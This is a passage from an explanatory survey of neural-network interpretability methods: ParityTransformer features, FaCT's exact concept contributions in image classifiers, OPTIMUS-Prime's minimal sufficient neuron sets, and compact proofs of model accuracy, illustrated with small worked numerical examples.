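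| | About 200 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, dense model | 2.13 billion tokens | 3.0 billion tokens |
| Training text, ParityTransformer | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| Ratio of training text | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Ratio of total training time | about 14 | about 8 |

After this additional training, the larger ParityTransformer did slightly better than the dense model on two standard language tests, scoring 38.5 against 37.0 percent on one and 31.1 against 29.3 percent on the other. It therefore needs more training to be understandable, but the finished model doesn't perform worse. With a fixed amount of training, however, the dense model would still be better. Both models are small and had little training by current standards, so the ratio could be different for larger ones.

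Mack and colleagues tested precision with Makelov and colleagues' protocol, which edits a few features at a time until the model's answer changes. On all three tasks, changing the answer took fewer edits with parity features than with the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on a dense model. The advantage was smallest for sentences like the one about Mary and John. That task depends heavily on attention, and the bottleneck covers only the input to the MLPs. An explanation through parity features therefore fully describes what enters each MLP, but not how information moves between tokens.

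The parity features showed almost no absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one, but their descriptions received lower automated scores, at 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two types of sparse autoencoder. The lower scores suggest that precise control came with some loss of understandability. But automated scores are weak evidence of understanding, and Mack and colleagues report no test with people.

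### Exact contributions in FaCT

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, applied a similar idea to image classifiers and made the contributions of the concepts add up exactly. Their network replaces the usual combination of a weighted sum, a bias and a threshold with a B-cos unit, which has no bias. For a weight vector ŵ of length 1, its output is

(ŵ · x) · |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1).

The first factor is an ordinary weighted sum. The second reduces the output when the input points in a different direction from the weights. Suppose x = (3, 4), ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2. The weighted sum is 3, the cosine is 3/5, and the output is 1.8.

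For this input, the unit gives the same result as a weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0), since 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. Every B-cos unit is equivalent to a weighted sum once the input is fixed, so for a given picture the whole network reduces to a single table of weights, W̃(x), and its output is exactly W̃(x) · x.

FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder at one or more hidden layers and passes only the rebuilt activations to the next layer. The score for class c is then a sum over the concepts,

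score_c = Σ_k contribution_k,

with nothing left over. In one photograph of a school bus, the concept "yellow" in an early layer supplied 4.3 percent of the score. The autoencoder's encoder also has no bias, so each concept's activation is an exact sum of contributions from the pixels. Both halves of the explanation are therefore complete, whichever layer the researcher chooses.

This guarantee is stronger than the one in attribution graphs, which reach an exact total by including error terms that nobody can interpret. FaCT discards the error before making its prediction. The explanation is exact for FaCT, but not for an ordinary classifier trained on the same data.

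An exact total also doesn't mean that a concept's contribution equals the effect of removing it. In the small example, the second input contributes 0 to the output of 1.8. Setting it to 0 changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output by 1.2, to 3. This happens because the weights in W̃(x) depend on the input, so they change when a concept is removed. To measure the effect of removing a concept, a researcher still has to run the network without it, as with activation times gradient and integrated gradients.

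Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that the concept contributions FaCT calculates identify important concepts better than existing approximate measures do. They also tested whether a concept highlights similar things in different pictures, using an independent image model, DINOv2, to compare the highlighted regions. FaCT's concepts were more consistent than those of earlier methods, and participants in a user study found them more interpretable. The researchers describe the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, as competitive. If that holds for other tasks, FaCT's main drawback is that it requires a special architecture, so it doesn't help with a classifier that is already in use.

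### The smallest set of neurons that guarantees a prediction

A researcher can fix the precision she needs and look for the smallest explanation that provides it, instead of balancing precision against size. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) requires that the neurons named in the explanation guarantee the predicted label, whatever values the other neurons in the layer take.

Suppose the five variables from the start of this section all have an activation of 1, and their weights contribute 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 points to the lead of "Labrador" over "tiger cat". A constant term subtracts 5 points, so "Labrador" leads by 3. If we fix some of the activations and let the others take any value from 0 to 1, the worst case for "Labrador" is that the others are all 0.

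- Fixing only the first variable leaves 4 − 5 = −1, so the cat could win.
- Fixing the first two leaves 6 − 5 = 1, so the Labrador wins whatever happens to the rest.

The first two variables are a sufficient explanation, and neither can be dropped. In general, for a rival class k and a set S of fixed variables, the worst-case lead is

Γ_k(S) = δ_k + Σ_{q in S} x_q Δ_q + Σ_{q not in S} min(0, Δ_q),

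where x_q is an activation between 0 and 1, Δ_q is the predicted class's weight for it minus the rival's, and δ_k is the difference between the constants. The set is sufficient if this lead is positive for every rival. The rules in Craven's thesis rest on the same principle.

OPTIMUS starts with all the neurons and removes them one by one for as long as the guarantee holds. The resulting set is minimal because it can't lose another neuron, but it may not be the smallest possible set. In the example, the first, third and fourth variables leave 5.5 − 5 = 0.5, and dropping any of them would break the guarantee, so this set is also minimal, even though the first two variables alone would be enough. Finding the smallest set is impractical for large layers, so Hoarau and colleagues compared quick rules for choosing which neuron to remove next.

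In a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds, the last hidden layer has 512 neurons, whose outputs go into the final weighted sum. Removing neurons by a rule that keeps the worst-case lead as large as possible left an average of 354, or 69 percent of the layer. A much faster rule, which removes the neurons that contribute least, left 372. Removing neurons in an arbitrary order left 434.

An explanation with more than 350 neurons is far too long for a person to follow, even though the task has only three classes. One reason for the length is that the guarantee covers every combination of activation values from 0 to 1, including many that no photograph would produce. Covering only realistic combinations would probably require fewer neurons but give a weaker guarantee. For layers whose activations have no fixed upper limit, Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating the range from samples,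 which would make the guarantee statistical rather than certain.

There may also be fewer concepts than neurons. Hoarau and colleagues observed that several neurons often represent the same concept. If 50 neurons all respond to beaks, one variable for "beak" might replace them, just as "dog face" replaced the ear and the snout.

To show the result to a user, OPTIMUS draws a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the selected neurons. The guarantee applies to the neurons' exact activations, not to the heatmap, because someone who kept the highlighted pixels and changed the rest of the photograph could change those activations. The method also requires bounded activations followed directly by a weighted sum, so it relies on approximate methods to connect the neurons to the input.

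### Compact proofs

OPTIMUS gives a guarantee for one prediction. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for guarantees about a network's accuracy over all its inputs. They studied small transformers that had to output the largest number in a short list. They wrote computer-assisted proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and compared the length of each proof with how close its bound was to the real accuracy.

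The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible list and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, it takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs.

A researcher who understands how the network works can avoid most of this effort. Suppose the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof might then check, for each pair of numbers, that the larger gets enough extra attention, which takes only 64², or 4,096, comparisons. If the explanation is wrong, the checks will fail or the proven accuracy will be low. Proof length therefore measures how much an explanation simplifies the network, and the researcher can't shorten the proof just by choosing an appealing description.

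Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random starting weights. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and they usually proved a lower accuracy. But when the understanding behind a proof was more faithful to the network, the proven accuracy was closer to the real one. A better explanation could therefore raise the proven accuracy without a longer proof, just as better variables raise the curve in the Labrador example.

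The main obstacle was the part of the network that had no recognisable structure. A short proof can't cover this part in detail, so it has to use a worst-case bound. Suppose the part leaves 20 small terms, each of which can lower the right answer's score by up to 0.1. These terms may nearly cancel on real inputs, but the proof has to allow for a total loss of 2 points. If the right answer leads by only 1.5 points, the proof can't count that input as correct, even though the network gets it right. The researcher has to find some structure in the terms, check them one by one in a longer proof, or accept a weaker guarantee.
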